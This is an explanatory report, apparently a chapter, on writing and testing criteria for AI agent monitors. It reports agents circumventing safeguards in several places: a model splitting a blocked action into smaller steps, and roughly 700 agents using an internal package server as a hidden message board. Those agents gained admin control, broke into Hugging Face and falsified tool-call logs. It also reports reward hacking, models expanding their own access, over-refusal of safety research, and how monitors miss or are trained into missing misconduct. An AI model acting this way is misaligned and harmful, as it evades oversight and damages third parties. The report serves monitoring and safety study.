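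A criterion can be reworded without the reviewers until several models agree on it, but He and colleagues warned that the agreed reading may not be the one its author intended. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing model split scoring instructions into smaller criteria, 75 of them across three datasets, and rewrote up to five in each group, starting with those on which a panel of AI judges disagreed most. The editing model used no human labels. After the rewriting, the judges agreed more with one another but did not agree more with people.

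### People change their criteria as they read

Even the human labels are less stable than the cycle requires. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine people who use language models in their jobs tested a tool called EvalGen. They used it to check how well a model had picked out the names of people, companies and other things in 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants could edit, and wrote several candidate checks for each. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their marks.

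The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift", and found two forms of it in the same five participants, who wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required that the extracted names be proper nouns, and at first failed any output with even one exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns.

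Some differences in what participants meant by a criterion became clear only when they saw the results. All of them had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that "#Nike" in a tweet should not produce a name at all, while another wanted "Nike" in the output without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character, and it matched only the second person's grades. Shankar and colleagues asked the nine participants how well the checks agreed with their own grades, and the ratings ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

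This was a small study of an extraction task, and none of the participants was looking for misconduct by an agent, but the same thing could easily happen with a monitoring policy. A reviewer might start by flagging every email that contains a customer's phone number, then come across one sent to a courier who needs the number. The team should label some cases before it settles the wording. It should also record which version of the criterion each label followed, and relabel old cases when the meaning changes. One participant twice graded an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so labels can stay consistent even after the reviewer has stopped agreeing with the criterion.

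In monitoring, reinterpreting a rule can lower the standard. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule after seeing the model's output may have been right to do so. But a reviewer who has watched agents attach the whole customer file 50 times without consequences may also come to regard it as normal. To tell a better understanding of the rule from a lowered standard, the team needs a reason for the change other than how common the behavior is.

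Later work tries to build on the drift instead of preventing it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from examples instead of asking people to state them in advance. It has to identify which features cases with the same score share and which distinguish them from cases with other scores. The rules must account for every case, so they become more complicated as the cases become more varied. This approach suits familiar behaviour. If no agent has ever copied a company's customer database, there is no example to learn from, and somebody has to write that criterion from the list of feared outcomes.

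### Choosing between two versions

Suppose the company tests an early draft of its customer-data criterion on 200 labelled trajectories, 40 bad and 160 acceptable. Version 1 flags 30 of the bad ones and 24 of the acceptable ones. The team reads the 24 needless flags and finds that 16 are for agents that sent customers their own invoices. It adds an exception: "Do not flag the agent for sending customers their own data." Version 2 flags 29 bad trajectories and 8 acceptable ones.

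| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad trajectories flagged, of 40 | 30 | 29 |
| Recall | 75% | 72.5% |
| Acceptable trajectories flagged, of 160 | 24 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 5% |
| Precision on this test set | 56% | 78% |

The exception removes 16 needless flags but causes one more miss. Before deciding, the team should read the missed trajectory. Suppose the agent sent a customer a file that also held 300 other people's invoices, and the monitor applied the exception too readily, as models often do. Limiting the exception to emails that contain "no other customer's data" might catch this case without bringing back the 16 needless flags. If there were no such obvious fix, the severity of the missed trajectory would matter more than the change of 2.5 percentage points.

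The single miss is also weak evidence of how many leaks the exception will let through in future. Version 2 missed one of the 30 bad trajectories that version 1 caught, and with so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from almost nothing to about 17%. The reduction in needless flags is much better established, although it too was measured on the cases that prompted the exception and still needs checking on the cases the team set aside.

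The tradeoff is different in ordinary work, where bad cases are rarer. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 trajectories are bad, one in 50 acceptable trajectories resembles the acceptable ones in the test set, and the rest never trigger a flag. Version 1 would then produce about 75 correct flags and 3,000 needless ones, and version 2 about 72 or 73 correct flags and 1,000 needless ones. At five minutes of review per flag, version 2 would save about 167 hours but miss two or three more bad trajectories.

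If reviewers had time for only 1,000 flags and took them in random order, they would find about 24 of the leaks with version 1 and about 68 with version 2, even though version 2 has lower recall. A company that can review every flag, or whose monitor blocks actions without waiting for a person, may still prefer version 1.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a revision the company made in response to real misconduct. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour. Staff monitoring the model's use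 noticed it and paused access.

The existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, blocking prohibited actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In one case, an automated check stopped the model, which then achieved the same result through smaller steps that the check did not recognise. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to avoid the check. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but someone reading the whole session would almost certainly have noticed what the model was doing.

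OpenAI therefore rebuilt its safeguards around the trajectory, meaning the model's sequence of actions. The new monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, and it considers where those actions are leading. Like OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT, it can pause the session and let the user decide whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests and gave users a better view of long sessions. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks and trained it to remember them better.

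OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses low in severity. It then restored limited access. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning them to interrupt less. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

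OpenAI gives no counts for the replay and does not publish the wording of the criteria before or after the change. The replays were also inexact, since the model does not always take the same actions and OpenAI could not fully reconstruct the original conditions. The severity grades are debatable too. One "low-severity" miss was a destructive command that did no damage only because it timed out, so the grade appears to reflect the result more than the attempt. Grading by result is defensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is a weaker basis for deciding whether a monitor is good enough, because the next such command may not time out.

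Criteria for trajectories also have drawbacks. For customer data, a criterion for single actions might be "the agent emails a customer file to an outside address". A criterion for trajectories might be "the agent's actions, taken together, are moving customer data out of the company". The second covers an agent that copies the file into a report, renames the report and publishes it the next day. But the monitor has to read far more text and predict where an unfinished sequence is going. If it flags the sequence only once the outcome is certain, the data may already be public. If it flags the first copy, it will interrupt many people who are writing ordinary reports. A company will usually want to keep the check on single actions for steps it can never allow and add the trajectory criterion for the rest.

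### Testing on misconduct that has not happened

OpenAI had real failures to replay, but there are few or no real examples of most outcomes developers fear. Developers therefore construct transcripts of the misconduct and count how many their monitors flag. They may ask a model to act as a misaligned agent, have staff write an attack, or edit a harmful step into a record of ordinary work. They can also reuse data from earlier training runs that they already know to be bad.

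Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), published with the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports several kinds of tests. In one, Anthropic ran the monitor that watches its reinforcement learning on a varied set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as severe problems during training.

The misses are more useful for revising criteria than the 90%. In one, the monitor noticed the model trying to exploit a tool in an unsupported way but recorded this as inefficient tool use, a milder category. In another, the model's instructions described the hack as permissible, and the monitor accepted that description. Developers use such instructions during training to stop a bad habit from spreading to other situations. The monitor was also unreliable when the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded,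 or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. A team could respond to the first two misses by rewriting the criterion's boundaries, but to catch a confident wrong answer, the monitor has to know the right one.

Constructed cases can also expose a question that the people who wrote the criterion never settled. Anthropic had a model write chains of thought in the role of a misaligned agent, and a monitor that saw only the model's own output flagged 72% of them. In some of the cases it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Whether the monitor should flag these cases depends on what the criterion is for. If the company only wants to stop damage, there is nothing to flag, because the model took no harmful action. Anthropic wanted such cases flagged when the signal was clear, presumably because considering a harmful action is itself evidence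 about the model.

A revised monitor can score higher on synthetic cases and lower on real ones. When Anthropic switched another of its monitors to a version that reasons before it decides, the share of synthetic dangerous transcripts it flagged rose from 92% to 100%. Of seven real internal transcripts that showed recklessness or a security risk, the old version flagged six and the new one five. Seven cases are too few to show that the monitor got worse at catching real misconduct, but the perfect score on the synthetic set does not show that it got better. The new version also flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic, up from 0.3%.

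Transcript length also affects detection. On one benchmark of 20 difficult cases, the newer monitor flagged 87%, but only 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came first. A team whose agents work for days should therefore test its criteria on long transcripts.

A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on how the test cases were constructed. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that the same monitor missed from under 1% to 23% of bad transcripts, depending on how the transcripts were made. This is a reason for caution about the tests that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all report for recent models. Anyone who reports a low miss rate therefore needs to explain why the constructed cases resemble what the agent might really do. Outside testers can supply cases the developer did not think of. Staff from Redwood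 Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

### What companies should report about their tests

A transcript that a monitor flags may still never reach a person. In April 2026, the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring pipeline discarded 95% of the first stage's flags, and a researcher saw summaries of the rest. The first stage flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the pipeline did not pass them on, probably because the second stage focused on pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic would have liked to see both incidents because they clearly went against what the users wanted.

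GovAI makes five recommendations so that outsiders can judge whether offline monitoring works:

1. Report what fraction of model outputs the monitors cover in each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attack transcripts the whole pipeline sends to human reviewers.
3. Report what fraction of those transcripts the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
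5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to the attacks that a misaligned model might really attempt.

One good figure is not enough to judge a monitoring system. Suppose a monitor covers half of all agent activity and flags 90% of the attacks it sees. Later filters pass on 80% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 75% of what reaches them. If these shares hold for every kind of attack, staff will act on 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 27%, of attacks. A company that published only the 90% would make the system look far more effective than it is. Delays matter too, since escalating a leak of customer data a month later does little for the customers. The figures for the filters and reviewers also mean little if the synthetic attacks used to measure them are unrealistic.

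GovAI considers current reporting on these points insufficient. Anthropic's figures mostly cover only the monitors' first flags. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misconduct. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

Anthropic's April report contains one figure of the kind GovAI wants. Staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. With only five cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic also says that it regularly updates the second stage's filters without measuring how this affects recall, so the figure may not describe the current pipeline.

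Information about coverage is also incomplete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, says that developers do not disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitor. Anthropic's April report gives sampling rates for some kinds of traffic and says that monitoring covers most agent use. But METR found in a trial assessment there that the monitoring did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code and missed every call by subagents, the helper agents that do parts of a main agent's task. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. A test that fed constructed transcripts straight into the monitor would not have revealed any of these gaps.

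### Why training on flags can weaken the monitor

Once a monitor finds misconduct, the developer will want to train the model to stop. The obvious method is to lower the model's reward whenever the monitor flags misconduct. But the model can avoid this penalty equally well by behaving properly or by misbehaving in a form the monitor does not detect.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 trajectories are bad and a monitor catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model against the monitor, which now catches only nine bad trajectories in 10,000. The model may be misbehaving only ten times, with the monitor still catching 90% of cases, or it may be misbehaving as often as before, with the monitor's recall down to 9%. The developer cannot tell which from the number of flags alone and needs other evidence, such as results from a second monitor that played no part in training or from reviewers who read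 unflagged trajectories.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studied a small language model that had learned to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor of its chain of thought. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught 1.4% of the model's hacks. One form of further training raised this to 54.5%, though the monitor then also flagged 20.1% of the cases without a hack. The paper's full method raised the share of truly correct solutions from 11.2% to 48.6%. Much of the recovery came from the model solving tasks properly instead of hacking them, not only from it becoming more honest about its hacks. This is an extreme case because the original training deliberately rewarded evasion, and a small model may behave differently from a large one.

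Milder pressure may do much less harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of its frontier models did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict an agent's behaviour. That finding concerns ordinary training, which mainly rewards completing tasks, and does not show that training against a monitor is safe. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July 2025, treated as open questions how much direct and indirect pressure monitoring can withstand and whether models would reason less openly if they knew that someone was reading their chains of thought.

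Anthropic says it does not train directly against the monitors it uses during training or after deployment. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff look for the cause and build a simple, fixed test that reproduces the problem. They try remedies against that test, using training data that resembles neither the test nor the original cases. They do not use the monitors in this process, so the monitors can still show whether the remedy worked. For instance, Anthropic found that a model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced this to an imbalance between training datasets that taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Staff corrected the imbalance without training the model on any safety research requests.

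Some information still passes from the monitors to the model, because flags influence which problems staff fix. After Mythos Preview misbehaved in early internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised actions such as expanding its own access or cleaning up destructively. Anthropic designed these tasks to differ from its evaluations and did not adjust them in response to evaluation results. This reduces the chance that the model learns only to pass a particular check, but customers who read the results cannot verify that the tasks and evaluations were kept separate.

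Anthropic has not always kept to its practice. A technical error let the software that assigns rewards see the model's chain of thought (CoT) in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, all in computer use, office work or a small group of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic does not know how much it changed the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as the third such incident. The first involved Claude Opus 4, and the second was a different error that exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes.

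OpenAI made a similar mistake with some of its models and asked Redwood Research to comment on its investigation. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern about deploying those models. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in a tiny share of its chains of thought, and lost reward only in those cases, it could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning. A general measure of monitorability might not change. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%, and expects that the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. But the developer might lose an early sign that the model has such a goal.

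Keeping monitors separate from reward software does not remove all the pressure on a model's reasoning. Redwood Research points out that rewarding a model for how its final answers look can also change how it reasons, and that developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, which may pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. A company that only deploys a model cannot control this, but it can retest the monitor on its labelled cases with each new version of the agent, using fresh trajectories from that version. This matters because the new agent's reasoning may contain much less of the evidence that a criterion relied on in the old agent's.

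## What happens when the criteria leave something out?

Retesting a monitor on labelled cases shows only how it handles behaviour that somebody thought to label. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging notes with other agents through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. Few people would have thought to list that as something to flag. In July, about 700 agents used a similar channel to coordinate the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since published what its staff saw and decided in those two months, which makes this the best documented case of a monitoring failure so far.

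### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The agents in the July break-in were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test, with OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards turned off so the results would show the models' full ability. They could install software through Artifactory but were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

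| Date in 2026 | What people or software noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Agents were still posting in June. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
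| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed under the agents' traffic. | Responders found that agents had administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. | OpenAI stopped the tests. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. |

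The responders on 27 June knew that agents had improvised a message board. But OpenAI says that a week later, neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge of incident detection and response. The repairs of 5 and 6 July dealt with a compromised server, but by 8 July agents were passing notes again, this time in folder names. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI reports no alert from those days.

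*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also gives an independent account of the days of the break-in. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. Their work therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI has described what its staff saw in May and decided in June.

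### Behaviour that no criterion names

OpenAI says its monitors now look for seven kinds of misbehaviour, from deception to destructive behaviour. These do not include agents talking to each other, which OpenAI trains its models to do through an official tool. The first post on the board, on 12 May, was a request for any reader to upload a missing file. It contained nothing harmful and misled nobody. A safety team could easily see such a note as a curiosity, and a security team could see it as a minor misuse of a package server. OpenAI now concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, which includes "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination".

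An omission of this kind does more damage in training than in ordinary use, because training rewards whatever works. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the first message board was open. OpenAI reviewed one of its training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Agents sometimes got what they needed from other agents and earned a reward, so although nobody had decided to encourage this behaviour, later versions of the model did it more often.

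Still, OpenAI had other chances to catch the problem after the missing criterion deprived it of an early warning. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a month later they had gained administrator rights by forgery. Anyone applying a criterion against "circumvention of safeguards" would have flagged both, even without knowing about message boards.

### Criteria applied to too small a unit

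OpenAI's long-running model had already shown that a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable trajectory. In the Hugging Face case, even reading an agent's whole trajectory wasn't enough to understand what it was doing. Some agents volunteered to take down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether Artifactory would then load an easier version that other agents had prepared. If it didn't, the volunteer would almost certainly fail. The messages show that the volunteer was giving up its score to gather information for the others, but a monitor that read only its trajectory might see a clumsy agent that had broken its own test.

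The agents coordinated these experiments. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often delegated parts of them further. Nine of 30 randomly picked agents had received work from it, directly or through intermediaries. It also appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take risks. A monitor could flag each of these agents separately without showing reviewers that they belonged to one operation.

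Separate flags also waste reviewers' time. If a monitor had flagged each of the 1,200 agents on the board once, and each flag took five minutes to review, reviewers would have spent 100 hours on a single incident, even though every flag was correct. One flag listing all 1,200 agents would have been better.

Reading all the trajectories together takes a lot of computation, and a language model cannot take in a thousand very long transcripts at once. An operator could instead apply the criterion "agents that should be isolated are exchanging information" to a server log, because every folder name that carried a message passed through one server. The monitor would read that server's log and flag any folder that several supposedly isolated agents create or consult, unless a software package explains it. This would catch the July board but miss a channel on a server that nobody had thought to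 log.

### Words read too narrowly

OpenAI says the agents that attacked Hugging Face "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its "flags", the pieces of data that an agent retrieves to prove that it has broken in. They could have produced the right answer to any task, but they held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way.

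This difference matters when writing a criterion for cheating. The wording suggested earlier, "the agent obtains its answer from a source that the task excludes", covers the agents that worked out the flags. Read literally, it does not cover an agent that searches another company's servers for clues about the scorer, because that agent already has its answer. The policy would need a second clause about investigating or interfering with how a task is graded. Its author could also state the purpose, that scores should reflect what the model can do, and hope that the monitor interprets "cheating" accordingly.

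"Internet access" can be misread in the same way. OpenAI's test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they could send requests to Artifactory, an approved internal server, and agents used it to fetch outside pages. If a monitor counted only connections from the agent's own machine as "the agent connects to the internet", it would have missed these fetches.

### Criteria that flag too much

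Broader wording can fix criteria that are too narrow, but it can also produce more alerts, which people may then be less likely to act on. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied primary care clinicians whose software showed reminders about their patients. Each additional reminder during a visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. Acceptance of a newly introduced reminder did not fall over time, so the number of alerts and their repetition seem to reduce acceptance more than familiarity does.

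There is no comparable study of people who review AI monitors' flags, but the conditions are similar. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a problem in all current frontier models, and most of what OpenAI counts as cheating is merely looking up answers. If every such case produced an alert, staff would see many of these alerts, one after another. They might then spend the same few seconds on an agent that was tampering with its grader as on the rest.

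A criterion can also work well in most settings but be too broad for one. A port sweep on an office network is a good reason to investigate, but agents told to attack software might run one as part of their task. OpenAI has not said whether its responders had seen many harmless alerts of this kind before 27 June, so alert fatigue is only one possible explanation for their decision.

### Activity outside coverage

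OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' reasoning well before July, but they mostly covered its own staff's use of coding agents and largely left out research workloads, such as training and testing. That choice made sense if the main danger was an agent damaging the company's code. But agents in training and testing had the most reason to cheat, since they were the ones being scored, and those in ExploitGym also had the fewest safeguards.

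Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' feedback platforms, a gap that was wider and lasted longer. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges in eleven months. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but according to Anthropic, many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the two kinds of attacker it plans for. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the same figures, but both outlets took them from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, so they are not independent counts.

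The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of flags, which explains why the gap lasted so long. If only the blocking had failed, someone checking the log would have noticed that flagged conversations had continued. With both turned off, the log was empty, just as it would have been if 50,000 people had never asked anything dangerous. A company can guard against this by regularly sending a harmless test message through every platform that is certain to trigger the classifier, and checking that the flag is recorded.

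To find out what it had missed, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, about nine per million exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and red-teaming, in which people try to get a model to misbehave, accounted for 378 more. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, but a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful applications.

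This is reassuring about the 62. It is weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, because finding nothing concerning in a sample of 30 is compatible with as many as 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. A malicious contractor would also be hardest to spot in those transcripts, since asking for dangerous information was part of the job. Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got hired by one of its vendors before April 2026. The search also depends on how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 detects, and neither outlet reports a figure.

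Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so nobody asked whether the classifiers were running there. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and now thinks it more likely that other similar gaps exist. After its models' break-ins during tests, Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most other kinds of internal agent use and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

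### Flags given too low a severity

Every earlier stage worked for the alert of 27 June: a criterion covered the port sweep, the tool was connected to the right network, the alert went off, and people investigated. A port sweep might be routine in a hacking test, but the investigators found something more serious. Agents that were meant to be isolated had a message board and a way into the rest of the network. The case still kept its original severity, which was too low to justify stopping a test.

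OpenAI has not explained the advice to let the run continue. The responders may have thought that agents in a hacking test were following instructions. They also seem not to have known how serious the case was. The agents gained administrator control on 26 June, but OpenAI reports finding evidence of it only on 5 July. A better procedure would have responders grade the case again based on what their investigation found, and consider what the agents could do next as well as the damage already done.

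Of the three failures, the missing criterion for communication between agents mattered least, because the agents also broke rules that any monitoring policy would contain. The gap in coverage mattered more, because the agents often wrote down what they were doing and no monitor was reading it. The response was the most serious failure, because some of OpenAI's staff had the essential facts by 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and the run continued.

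Stopping the run might not have prevented the attack. The July agents were in new runs and used a different flaw to get out, and their model had already learned to look for such channels. But after a halt, someone would have had to decide whether it was safe to restart, and the message board would have been hard to ignore in that decision.

### Would OpenAI's present monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor, if it had been running then, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timeline makes this plausible. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, agents resumed using it as a message board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and they first extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. For the claim to hold, the monitor would have needed to page someone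 within about 36 hours of the first message after the rebuild. Agents started the main board on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 of them had sent over a thousand messages on it.

The independent findings also suggest that the evidence was easy to read. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the others. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. A monitor reading the chains of thought would have had many chances to notice at least one of these agents.

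But OpenAI knew what to look for. It says that hindsight has made its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour in past transcripts, but does not say whether the deployed monitor uses the same criteria. OpenAI did revise and expand that monitor after the incident. If it used these transcripts to write or adjust the criteria, then a replay of the incident shows that the monitor flags the example it was built around. That is worth checking, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would have caught the incident if nobody had anticipated it.

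Auto-review, OpenAI's monitor for its coding agent, is a somewhat fairer test because OpenAI was already using it in its products when the incident happened. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tried. OpenAI does not report how many transcripts it tried or whether it had changed the policy since the incident.

The claim also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that paged the security team every day about some agent's cheating would have paged them before the break-in too. OpenAI doesn't say how many other pages the same monitor would have sent that week across all of its training and testing, which an outsider would need to know to judge the claim.

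It is also unclear what the page would have come early enough to prevent. At 08:30 on 9 July, nearly two days before they got into Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code inside an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. A page on the evening of 9 July would fit OpenAI's claim but be too late to protect that customer.

Staff also have to act on an alert. On 27 June they received a correct one and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, they should pause an activity unless they can show that the flag is false. This change may do more to prevent a repeat than the monitor will.

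The two accounts differ on one point that matters for monitoring in general. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, by running a different command from the one recorded. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. The monitors may read a different log from the one the investigators received, or OpenAI may have been describing other attempts. Until somebody explains the difference, a company that relies on records of tool calls should check that an agent cannot change them.

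The current monitor would probably have flagged the agents in time. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat, so no outsider has tested this claim. A replay also cannot show how the monitor would handle a kind of misconduct that its authors have not yet seen.

### Catch-all clauses

The simplest way to look for unlisted behaviour is to add a final catch-all criterion, such as "flag anything else that the company would want to know about". OpenAI's list of seven categories begins with "including", which also leaves the monitor free to flag other signs of misalignment. With a catch-all, a monitor might well have flagged the first post on the message board. An agent asking strangers for a file through a package server is odd, and a language model can recognise that without a specific rule.

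The weakness of a catch-all criterion is that the model decides what is worth knowing. The monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, which had no definition of misbehaviour, raised many false alarms. A catch-all therefore should not block anything or page anyone. A company can give it a separate queue, have a person read a fixed number of its flags each week, and require the monitor to state what is unusual about each case. When the same kind of case keeps turning up, someone can write a specific criterion for it.

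### Summarising and clustering transcripts

A catch-all applies to one case at a time. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, looks for patterns across large numbers of conversations, and nobody has to define the groups in advance. Claude first summarises what each conversation is about. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and groups the summaries whose lists are close. Claude gives each group a title and a description without personal details, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

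Clio found a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam meant to raise websites' search rankings. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, but the similarity of the prompts revealed the network. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers, which sometimes missed harmful text when a user asked only for a translation of it, and which wrongly flagged players working out combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons.

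Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation, published in early 2025, adapts the idea to agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can start with an overview and check the original record where something looks wrong. It is meant for harms that only show up in aggregate. For example, thousands of clicks on an advertisement from the same customer may be fraud, even though one click is ordinary.

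By 2026, investigators were using similar methods on records of agents' misconduct. Wijk and colleagues had AI models sort the board's messages by purpose and found that from 10 July most were about ways to fool the scorer. Their classifier could not reliably separate attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

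All these methods are better at finding common behaviour than rare behaviour. Clio discards small groups to protect users' privacy, so one person's unusual conversation should not appear in its results. The 700 agents attacking Hugging Face would have formed an obvious group, but the lone agent that posted on 12 May would have been hidden in a larger group of agents looking for files. Summaries also lose detail. A fair summary of that agent's work would be "The agent installed packages and looked for a missing file", which leaves out the note.

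Investigators can search directly for a problem they already know about. Anthropic did this after its models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that these were the only ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered a fourth in August, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January. Anthropic's much larger search found no others as severe, but it was limited to signs of internet access and would not have found a different kind of misconduct in the same transcripts.

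### Anomaly detection and bait

In the Hugging Face case, unusual activity alerted OpenAI twice. Artifactory crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July, and on 19 July the security tool flagged account activity outside the normal pattern. Neither alert depended on anyone having anticipated that agents might cooperate. But both came late. The agents had held administrator control for over a week by the time of the crash, and the 19 July alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems and led to Hugging Face only through the stored credentials.

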